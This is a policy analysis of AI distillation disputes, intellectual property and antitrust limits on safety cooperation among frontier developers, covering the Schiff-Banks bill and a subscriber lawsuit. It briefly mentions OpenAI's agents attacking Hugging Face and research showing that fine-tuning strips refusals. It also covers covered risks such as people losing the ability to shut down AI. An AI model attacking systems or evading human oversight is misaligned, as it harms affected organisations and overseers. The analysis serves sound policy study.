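In 2026 the main public dispute over copying concerned distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said they had breached its terms of service and regional restrictions, but conceded that distillation is a legitimate method, which developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) treated the case as a dispute about where standard industry practice becomes theft.

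Google and OpenAI also disclosed distillation campaigns in 2026, according to Just Security. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing Kimi K3. Meserole told Congress that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. He heads an organisation whose members include the three American companies. Foreign developers' own research may also have narrowed the gap.

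DeepSeek had faced a similar accusation from OpenAI in 2025. When it published its R1 model in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek told reviewers that it had not trained R1 to copy reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It added that it had trained the underlying model on web pages, which could include text written by other AI systems. A model can therefore learn from some of a rival's outputs even if its developer never opened an account with the rival, and similar answers alone don't prove a deliberate campaign.

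Intellectual property law fits this dispute poorly. American copyright protects only works with a human author, and developers commonly give customers whatever rights exist in a model's outputs. A company can hardly claim that an answer it has shown to a customer is secret, though its trade secret claim could be stronger if someone used false identities to extract a model's abilities. A breach of contract is easier to argue, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. In 2023 another group of researchers trained Vicuna on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, so the group did not have to collect them from OpenAI. A court order may also be hard to enforce against a company in another country, which helps explain why American developers want to act jointly.

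Whether a copied model keeps the original's safety behaviour depends largely on what the copier asks the original for. Just Security claims that safeguards do not reliably survive distillation but cites no test, and related experiments support a more qualified view. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca's ordinary, harmless examples. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 5 to about 30 percent. Training only on helpful answers can thus weaken a model's existing refusals.

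Developers can also copy refusals on purpose. Federico Bianchi and colleagues, in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write safe responses to dangerous requests, then mixed a few hundred of these examples into the training data for a version of Meta's Llama. The examples were about 3 percent of the data, and they made the model substantially safer. Adding too many made it refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

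A copier that asks only for programming help should therefore expect its model to learn programming but few refusals. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that some traits can pass to a copy without appearing in the text. A model trained to like owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. But this generally worked only when both models started from the same base model, so it is unlikely to carry one company's safety training into another company's model.

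The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 fit this pattern, since the model had strong cyber abilities and weak safeguards to stop it from attempting attacks. But the tests did not cover how Moonshot trained it. Even if Kratsios is right about the distillation, Moonshot may have copied no refusals, or copied some and lost them in later training.

### Would stronger rights help?

Strong intellectual property rights can give a company a reason to invest in safety methods. If a developer spends $20 million on a classifier that resists jailbreaks and licenses it to five rivals for $5 million each, it earns more than it spent. If rivals can copy the classifier for free, the developer has to recover the cost from its own customers. A company with enforceable rights can also show its method to a rival during negotiations with less fear that the rival will copy it.

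But rivals may decide the fee is too high, and if all five rebuild the classifier instead, they spend another $100 million on the same result. A small developer that would gain only $1 million from the classifier will neither pay for it nor rebuild it, even if using it would spare outsiders $50 million in harm. Exclusive rights are worth only what rivals or customers will pay, so they do little to encourage work on rare catastrophes, which customers seldom consider.

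Evidence from other industries suggests that large companies' patents can obstruct small companies. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015), by Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman, compared American patents that an appeals court upheld with those it struck down. Because judges were assigned at random, the study could separate the effect of the ruling from the quality of the patent. Later inventors cited a patent about 50 percent more often, on average, after the court struck it down. The effect came mainly from small companies building on large companies' patents, in fields that included computing and electronics. The study measured inventions that build on earlier ones, so it provides less evidence about the simple adoption of existing inventions.

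Companies tend to rely on secrecy. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 American industrial laboratories in 1994 for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). In most manufacturing industries, managers considered secrecy and being first to market more effective than patents at protecting the profits from an invention. AI developers have even more reason to rely on secrecy, because they run their products on their own servers, while manufacturers have to sell theirs to people who can take them apart.

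Secrecy is therefore probably the biggest legal obstacle to adopting another company's safety method. All five methods traced earlier appeared in papers, but a rival that wanted to use them mostly lacked data, thresholds and experience. Weaker patents would not supply any of these. Contracts matter more for outside testing, because a developer can suspend an account without going to court. But they restrain careful companies and universities more than determined copiers. The Stanford researchers followed OpenAI's terms and kept Alpaca out of commercial use, while Anthropic says the rivals it accused opened thousands of false accounts.

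## What antitrust law allows AI companies to do together

A company that wants the data, thresholds and practical experience behind a rival's safety method can usually get them only from the rival. Because the two compete, antitrust law limits what they can agree on. The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade".

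### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A company may delay its own model for any reason, but two companies that agree to delay theirs may break the law. Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long read the act as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints.

The per se rule makes some agreements between competitors illegal without proof of harm, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. A good purpose is no defence. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm. The companies can then show a benefit, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it.

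Which rule a court applies often decides the case. Michael Carrier, a law professor, found that between 1999 and 2009 American courts disposed of 97 percent of rule-of-reason cases at the first step, because the plaintiff had not shown harm to competition.

A private plaintiff who wins receives three times the loss, plus legal costs. If an illegal agreement cost ten million subscribers $5 each, the damages would be $150 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies. State attorneys general can also sue when federal enforcers choose not to, as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

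### From publishing a method to agreeing on a slowdown

Publishing a safety method carries almost no antitrust risk, because the publisher makes no agreement with anyone and each rival can adopt the method for its own reasons. A public statement creates a risk only if it invites rivals to restrict competition. In 2006 the marketing company Valassis settled an FTC complaint that it had used a conference call with analysts to invite its rival to end a price war. The FTC did not have to show that the rival had accepted.

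Companies that exchange incident reports have an agreement, but courts normally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, considering what the companies exchange and how many companies there are. In 1969 the Supreme Court condemned an exchange of current prices among makers of cardboard boxes, partly because relatively few sellers dominated the market. Companies can more easily use such information to match each other's behaviour when there are only a few of them. Because there are few frontier AI developers, they need to be more careful than companies in a fragmented industry.

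A report describing the prompt that defeated a filter, and the company's fix, has little to do with price or output. The antitrust risk increases if the report also reveals that the fault was in an unreleased model, what that model can do and when the company now expects to sell it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly distinguishes technical details of threats and defences, which companies can usually share, from discussions of capabilities, training investment or release dates. Companies can reduce the risk by removing commercial details or having an outside body combine the reports.

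A common test also usually comes under the rule of reason. It helps competition because customers can compare models more easily when every developer measures the same thing. The carmakers' consent decree left them free to exchange information about test methods. The main danger is that established companies design the test to exclude a rival, as the boiler and steel-pipe cases showed.

Agreeing on a release threshold is riskier than sharing information because it limits what companies may sell. Suppose three developers agree not to release any model that completes more than 20 percent of a set of cyberattack tasks. If one of them would otherwise have sold a model that completes 25 percent, with additional monitoring, the agreement has kept a product off the market. The developers could argue that they had only set a minimum standard of quality. Their argument would be stronger if an independent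 body had recommended the threshold and each company remained free to ignore it.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a more elaborate version. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notified developers pause work on similar models. The developers investigate and reduce the danger, then resume when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but a high risk if they sign a formal agreement.

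Felstead finds it easier to defend an arrangement in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Courts can also treat separate contracts as a single conspiracy if each company knew that the others were joining and that the plan depended on their participation, as the Supreme Court did with film distributors in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939).

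An agreement to slow model releases carries the greatest antitrust risk. If three developers that each release a new model every four months agree to wait eight, customers get three new models from each in two years instead of six. A court could easily call that a limit on output and apply the per se rule. Firm commitments, compliance checks and penalties for cheating would help make a slowdown work, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

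Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This isn't an agreement, but it is harder to present as an independent decision because it depends on what rivals do. The law firm Holland & Knight distinguishes an agreement between companies to slow development from one in which they invest jointly in safety research and set their own timelines.

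Sharing most of what a company needs to copy a safety method carries less antitrust risk, because it does not limit what anyone sells. The shared material might include training examples for a classifier, advice on setting its threshold and descriptions of failed experiments. Antitrust law is therefore a more serious obstacle to joint restraint than to the spread of methods.

### Why safety is a weak defence

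The leading case on safety as a defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned engineers from discussing fees with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do worse work, which could endanger the public.

The Supreme Court called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and rejected it without deciding whether price competition made buildings less safe. It reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition as the general rule, so a court could not excuse an agreement on the ground that competition was harmful in one industry.

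Under the rule of reason, only benefits to competition count. Suppose an agreed slowdown raised prices by $100 million but prevented $1 billion of expected harm to people who never bought an AI product. An economist would count both amounts, but a court that followed *Professional Engineers* would count only the $100 million. The Supreme Court took the same approach in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), where dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers and claimed this protected patients from bad decisions about their care.

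A defendant can still cite safety benefits if it can connect them to competition. If customers want models that don't leak their data, for example, a joint test can help them find one. Joint research can also produce a better product than any partner could build alone. This argument is weakest for methods that prevent rare catastrophes, because customers seldom pay for them. Companies therefore also have the least commercial reason to adopt these methods.

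Some courts have been more flexible. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court sent back a ruling against universities that had agreed to base financial aid only on need, because the trial judge had not properly considered the universities' social aims. Felstead suggests that a court might also be more lenient towards pauses triggered by tests, because the dangers of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before knowing whether a court agreed.

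Some antitrust experts would not want courts to make such an exception. One respondent to a survey in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that if safety could excuse harm to competition, companies would soon ask courts to accept other social and economic aims as excuses too. Another pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

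### The protection in statutes and guidelines

Congress has reduced the risk of joint research. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 required courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. In 1993 Congress extended it to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual loss. In the earlier example, this would reduce damages from $150 million to $50 million.

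The act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so two developers that built a classifier together would probably qualify. But it excludes agreements that restrict output (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*), so it would not protect an agreement to slow development. It also does not suit researchers who want to warn a rival about a new jailbreak the same day. According to Just Security, such work often has no formal contract, so the companies have no agreement to report to the agencies. The agencies also publish the partners' names and general aims, which a company may prefer to keep private.

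In 2004 Congress extended the same protections to organisations that develop standards. To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might not qualify if the three companies kept control of it. The law protects only the organisation, so a company that manipulated a standard through its employees on the committee would still face triple damages.

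Until December 2024, companies could also consult guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the Justice Department and the FTC had published in 2000. Under the guidelines, the agencies normally would not challenge a collaboration if its members together held no more than 20 percent of the market, or joint research if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work. These two safety zones did not cover agreements that were illegal per se.

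The safety zones would have been of limited use to the leading AI developers, because a collaboration is more likely to fall outside them when there are few companies. In the four-firm market described earlier, even the two smallest companies together hold 35 percent. If only those four could do a certain kind of safety research, a joint project by two of them would leave two competitors.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines, arguing that they were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented. The withdrawal did not make any collaboration illegal, since the guidelines had never bound courts, but company lawyers lost an official document they could cite when approving joint work. Some cooperation evidently continued, because the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their information-sharing agreement three months later.

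### How European law differs

European Union law also starts with a ban. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. But under Article 101(3), even a restrictive agreement is lawful if it meets four conditions:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
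- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
- The companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Any type of agreement can in principle qualify for this defence, but price-fixing and output limits seldom meet the conditions. An American court applying the per se rule would not consider such a defence.

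Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a technical standard normally causes no problem under Article 101 if everyone can help develop it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it and access is on fair terms. The chapter on sustainability is more permissive and lets participants bind themselves to a minimum standard if they remain free to exceed it and meet several other conditions. One of these is that either the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants' combined market share is at most 20 percent.

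The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include social aims, but they don't mention catastrophic risks from AI. They also require an agreement's benefits to reach the customers who bear its cost. Companies can more easily argue that a safety standard meets this requirement if 80 percent of the people it protects use AI products than if 5 percent do. Like their US counterparts, the guidelines do not bind the courts.

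A case about diesel cars shows the limits of what EU antitrust law lets competitors do together. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler on the size of tanks for AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, and on how far a car could drive between refills. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. All three had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but avoided competing to do so. The Commission did not object to them standardising the tank's filler neck or jointly developing dosing software.

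European and American law treat sharing tools and tests in much the same way. The main difference is that companies in Europe would have a recognised way to argue that the benefits of a binding safety threshold outweigh its harm to competition. A frontier developer that sells in both markets would still have to satisfy the American rules.

### Whether legal fear is what stops sharing

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all suggested that antitrust law discourages them from working together on safety or security. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say privately that their companies' lawyers are a central reason for the lack of cooperation.

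The most specific evidence comes from Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, who testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation. Each company sees only some of the suspicious accounts, network addresses and prompts, so a company that blocks an account may not know that the same group has opened others with a rival.

This testimony is fairly persuasive because every member loses when a foreign developer copies American models, so rivalry gives them less reason to stay silent. The legal concern is also real, since a court might treat an agreement to refuse the same customers as a boycott and an agreement to delay releases to prevent copying as a limit on output. But Meserole represents companies that would benefit from more legal protection, and he was describing a security threat, not the exchange of safety methods.

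Sceptics of an antitrust exemption think the law already permits most of this work. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work", according to Mondaq. Current enforcers have also been sceptical. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

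On safety methods, the companies' conduct supports the sceptics. Publishing a method raises almost no antitrust issue, but Google DeepMind reportedly delayed papers for competitive reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results without an antitrust exemption. Felstead suggests they may have chosen models already on sale because they feared legal scrutiny of unreleased ones, but commercial secrecy would explain the choice equally well.

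Fear of antitrust law and rivalry between companies probably prevent different kinds of cooperation. Legal fear could plausibly explain why companies don't agree on which accounts to block or when to release a model. Rivalry better explains why a company withholds training data, thresholds or research results that it could legally publish. Even the Just Security article, which calls for Congress to act, concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

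Experience with cybersecurity suggests that fear of antitrust law can deter companies from sharing information even when the law permits it. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies announced that antitrust law should not be an obstacle, and Congress added a statutory exemption in 2015. Neither step is evidence of how much sharing increased as a result.

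### The September essay and the lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI was speeding up its own development faster than safety research could keep up, and cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He proposed three steps, which Holland & Knight summarise:

- Developers would give outside evaluators continuing access to their systems, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to do this without waiting for others.
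- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. A model that reached a certain capability would have to pass set safety checks before its developer continued, and companies might also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI.
- Governments, including undemocratic ones, would agree on limits and inspections.

The first step needs no agreement between competitors, but the second could involve both a shared threshold and an agreed slowdown. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

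Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Altman added that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or new laws before starting work.

Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

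The plaintiffs say the coordination largely took place on the day of the essay, but they also allege that it began months earlier. They cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. The statement could help the plaintiffs, because it suggests a motive for acting together, or the companies, because it suggests they had not yet done so.

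To survive a motion to dismiss, plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. Supporting an essay is not obviously a promise to delay a product, and Amodei's request for a waiver suggests he thought the difficult part still lay ahead. OpenAI had its own reason to slow down, as it had paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, before the essay appeared. Altman's statement may help the plaintiffs, though he could have meant work that OpenAI would do alone.

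The reported rulings so far concern procedure, not whether an illegal agreement existed. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other companies, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

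Whatever its merits, the suit gives company lawyers a concrete reason for caution. Public support for a safety proposal led to a claim for damages in less than a week, and federal enforcers could not have prevented the claim by promising not to sue.

In November 2026 a group of non-profits asked a California court to stop five developers from building more advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. A court order or statute requiring all of them to stop would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a legal requirement is not a conspiracy.

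Informal government approval gives much less protection. On 29 September several large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and encouraged their joint buying programme, which kept petrol prices up. The Supreme Court held that such approval would not have given them immunity. The accord would therefore not protect an agreement on release dates, though the companies can discuss tests at these meetings fairly safely.

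### Project Glasswing and the companies outside it

Cooperation on safety can also harm companies outside it. A company can normally choose its own customers, so Anthropic's decision to limit its Mythos Preview model to members of Project Glasswing carries little risk under section 1. The risk would increase if members helped decide which of their competitors could join.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press was a cooperative of newspapers that shared news, and its rules let members make it harder for local competitors to join. The Court held the rules illegal even though other news agencies existed. In a 1985 case about a cooperative of office-supply shops, the Court clarified that excluding a competitor is not always illegal per se. For the per se rule to apply, a plaintiff generally has to show that the group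 has market power or controls something that companies need to compete.

Early access to a powerful model might meet that test in some markets. A security company that can use Mythos Preview to check its customers' software could find flaws that a rival without access would miss, and then win the rival's customers.

Security is a good reason to keep such a group small. If each member independently had a 1 percent chance of leaking access to the model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 percent with 10 members and 63 percent with 100. But this only justifies limiting the number of members, not choosing the largest companies or the developer's business partners. Published criteria for joining, such as secure systems and responsibility for widely used software, would make the choice easier to defend. Members could also share the fixes they develop with outsiders without sharing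 the model.

One company's restrictions may not be enough if a rival releases a comparable model to everyone. Just Security argues that developers would have to coordinate limited releases to delay foreign copying effectively. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.6 to a small group first, but at the government's request, not by agreement with Anthropic. If the two companies agreed on who could use their models and for how long, they would be both limiting output and choosing which companies to exclude.

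## Proposed antitrust and access remedies

Most proposed remedies affect only one or two steps in the spread of safety methods and standards. An antitrust exemption would remove one reason companies withhold safety methods from each other. Audits, research protections and publication requirements would uncover information that companies don't volunteer. Structural remedies would change the terms on which smaller companies buy computing power and use large developers' models.

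### What the Schiff-Banks bill permits

The most detailed proposal for an exemption is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers six risks from AI:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens US national security.
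- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, badly enough to affect security or public health.
- People lose much of their ability to oversee, restrict or shut down an AI system.
- AI improves itself, or helps other AI improve itself, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the first four outcomes.
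- Someone could gain unauthorised access to a model, and this would either create a substantial risk of one of the other outcomes or benefit one of the four countries.

The list includes the rare catastrophes that customers seldom pay companies to prevent. It leaves out bias, invented facts and most harm to individual users.

The bill exempts two kinds of conduct. First, companies may exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, in good faith and solely to understand or reduce it. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, so a developer could give a rival much of what published papers leave out, such as the training examples for a classifier that blocks weapons advice and the help of an engineer to install it.

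A purpose counts as exclusive only if no more than an "insubstantial part" of the work serves anything else. A weapons classifier should qualify easily. Learning from human feedback probably would not, because it also makes a chatbot more useful. A company that receives help must use it only against covered risks and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. A small company would need someone to design and run those controls.

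Second, companies may agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI if the only purpose is to reduce covered risks. They must first send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They don't need a reply, so they could begin a pause the same day. The bill sets no limit on how long a pause could last.

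The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company can still be sued and must show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the bill allows. The bill therefore reduces the risk of triple damages more than it reduces the cost of a lawsuit.

Under a further clause, the exemption does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. But this clause covers only the exchange of information and assistance, not agreed delays. The omission matters little for price-fixing, since a price agreement does not delay or limit AI, but it matters more for boycotts. If three developers agreed to withhold their best models from one group of customers, they would be limiting the models' use, and a court would have to decide whether safety was their only purpose.

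The department must keep the notices confidential and may use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. It can get one if the companies fail to prove their defence, or if it shows that their agreement is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. A pause that let a less careful developer take the lead might meet the second test. Confidentiality protects details that could help an attacker, but a small developer may never learn that the leading companies agreed to stop, or which danger led them to do so.

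The bill does not require anyone to share anything. A company could still keep a method secret because it is commercially valuable, and a group of large companies could share only among themselves. The exemption would therefore help most with cooperation that companies want but their lawyers discourage, such as identifying the accounts behind a distillation campaign.

Supporters accept that the bill only gives permission, but argue that this would still change how companies behave. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argues that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent", according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Google, the Future of Life Institute and several other safety groups endorsed the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic are not listed as endorsers. The sponsors mostly present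 the bill as protection against foreign theft, and the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a defence against Chinese espionage, but the clause on delays is much broader than that description suggests.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026), and a companion bill is before the House. Neither appears to have advanced since.

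### The cybersecurity precedents

The Schiff-Banks bill copies much of its structure from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That act followed a 2014 statement by the antitrust agencies that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by exchanging technical information about cyber threats, such as malware signatures. Mondaq points out that a similar statement could cover jailbreaks and model vulnerabilities, but would not settle whether companies may discuss release dates or the pace of development.

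The 2015 act turned the agencies' reassurance into a statutory exemption for cyber threat information and defensive measures. It does not permit competitors to agree on delays. Its list of prohibited conduct also includes exchanging customer lists and plans for future competition, which the Schiff-Banks bill's list omits. Omitting customer lists would help AI companies compare suspicious accounts, but omitting competitive plans is harder to justify, since companies could discuss a flaw in an unreleased model without revealing when they intend to sell it.

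The 2015 act also had an expiry date, and it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress extended it. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would renew it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The Schiff-Banks bill has no expiry date. Such a date can interrupt useful sharing, but it also forces Congress to reconsider an exemption.

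Senator Schiff's office calls the 2015 act a success but gives no figures for how much information sharing it produced. The act is better evidence that Congress can write a narrow exemption without obvious abuse than that such an exemption gets companies to share information.

Felstead suggests another model for agreed delays, in which Congress would amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow limits on output that are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk. The process would be transparent, time-limited and open to review. Schiff and Banks's bill would also require a link to a specific risk, but it has no time limit and keeps the notices secret. Felstead's version would give outsiders a better chance of challenging an agreement that merely protected its members.

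### Guidance instead of an exemption

The Justice Department and the FTC could also reassure companies without new legislation. In a business review letter, the department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. In 2020 it told Avanci, which licenses patents for connected cars, that its 5G licensing platform was unlikely to harm competition, partly because patent owners could still license their patents separately. The department normally publishes these letters, so other companies can copy an arrangement it did not intend to challenge.

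Business review letters can take months, which is too slow for a warning about a new jailbreak. They suit standing arrangements better, such as a common format for incident reports. The agencies can also choose to act faster. During the Covid pandemic, they promised to answer urgent requests within seven days.

In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines to replace those they had withdrawn in December 2024. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that usually favours lighter antitrust enforcement, asked them to restore the old safety zone for collaborations with up to 20 percent of the market. It also proposed a 25 percent limit for joint research, as in the European Union, and two years of continued protection for partners that outgrow the limit.

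Even the higher limit would do little for the leading AI developers. In the earlier eight-firm market, two companies would together hold exactly 25 percent and could use the research safety zone but not the general one. In the four-firm market, no two companies could use either zone.

ICLE's proposal for data would be more useful, because it applies whatever the companies' market share. Companies could share data, including AI training data, if they met four conditions:

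- An independent body runs the arrangement.
- The data is combined or anonymised.
- Companies leave out current prices, output and business plans.
- Other companies can get access on non-discriminatory terms.

The fourth condition directly addresses the fear that large companies will form a closed group. The Schiff-Banks bill has no similar condition. A pool of training examples for safety classifiers could meet all four conditions.

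ICLE takes some of its conditions from old health-care guidelines, which required shared data to be at least three months old and to come from at least five contributors, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. A group of four frontier developers would have been too small to qualify, and a three-month-old jailbreak may no longer work. Copying those rules exactly would protect competition but prevent developers from sharing much of the information.

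A serious weakness of guidance is that it does not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, though courts may find it persuasive. It can reassure a company that wants to share technical information, but such sharing is probably lawful anyway. It offers little protection to companies that agree to slow down, and four subscribers have already sued over an alleged agreement of that kind.

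### The dispute over an exemption

Antitrust officials responded coolly to Dario Amodei's request for a "narrow waiver" in September 2026. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was suspicious of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that regulation makes it harder to enter the market, and that an exemption would let the companies already in it cooperate behind that barrier. He called the combination "moat-digging", according to Mondaq. He was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

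Ferguson's objection is strong where companies both help write the rules and decide together when to release their models. It is weaker against sharing safety methods, which would make it easier for new companies to enter the market if they could take part. His position is consistent with his earlier dissent from the withdrawal of the collaboration guidelines, since he can want clear guidance and still oppose an exemption.

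Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open to discussion. He said the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI, and that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting. None had asked for one by mid-September, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. But on 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

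Woodward's predecessor, Omeed Assefi, had described the same tension in April. He was open to "creative solutions" but still wanted to stop unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Two antitrust enforcers from the Biden administration also oppose an exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous and untested products. Jonathan Kanter, who thinks antitrust law already allows legitimate work on safety, added that companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. Supporters of an exemption can reply that a company that takes more care than its competitors may lose customers to them. Khan's approach partly answers this, because a product safety law binds every company. But courts usually apply such laws after someone has been hurt, which would be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

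Smaller developers worry about being left out. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, wrote that a small group of "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules. Hanley and Rao of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly advocacy group, also distrust the request for an exemption. However, they propose a way to structure safety talks until the government shows more leadership.

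The developers also disagree among themselves about whether they need an antitrust waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks and that the three did not need a waiver to discuss it. His statement weakens the claim that companies can't cooperate on safety under current law, though he was not referring to an agreed slowdown.

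In answers published on 17 November, most of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce rejected an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One argued that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change a statute. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with the safety concerns under existing law. A third preferred direct regulation, arguing that developers had shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public. The answers are anonymous, and the Chamber represents businesses, but it chose experts with a wide range of political views.

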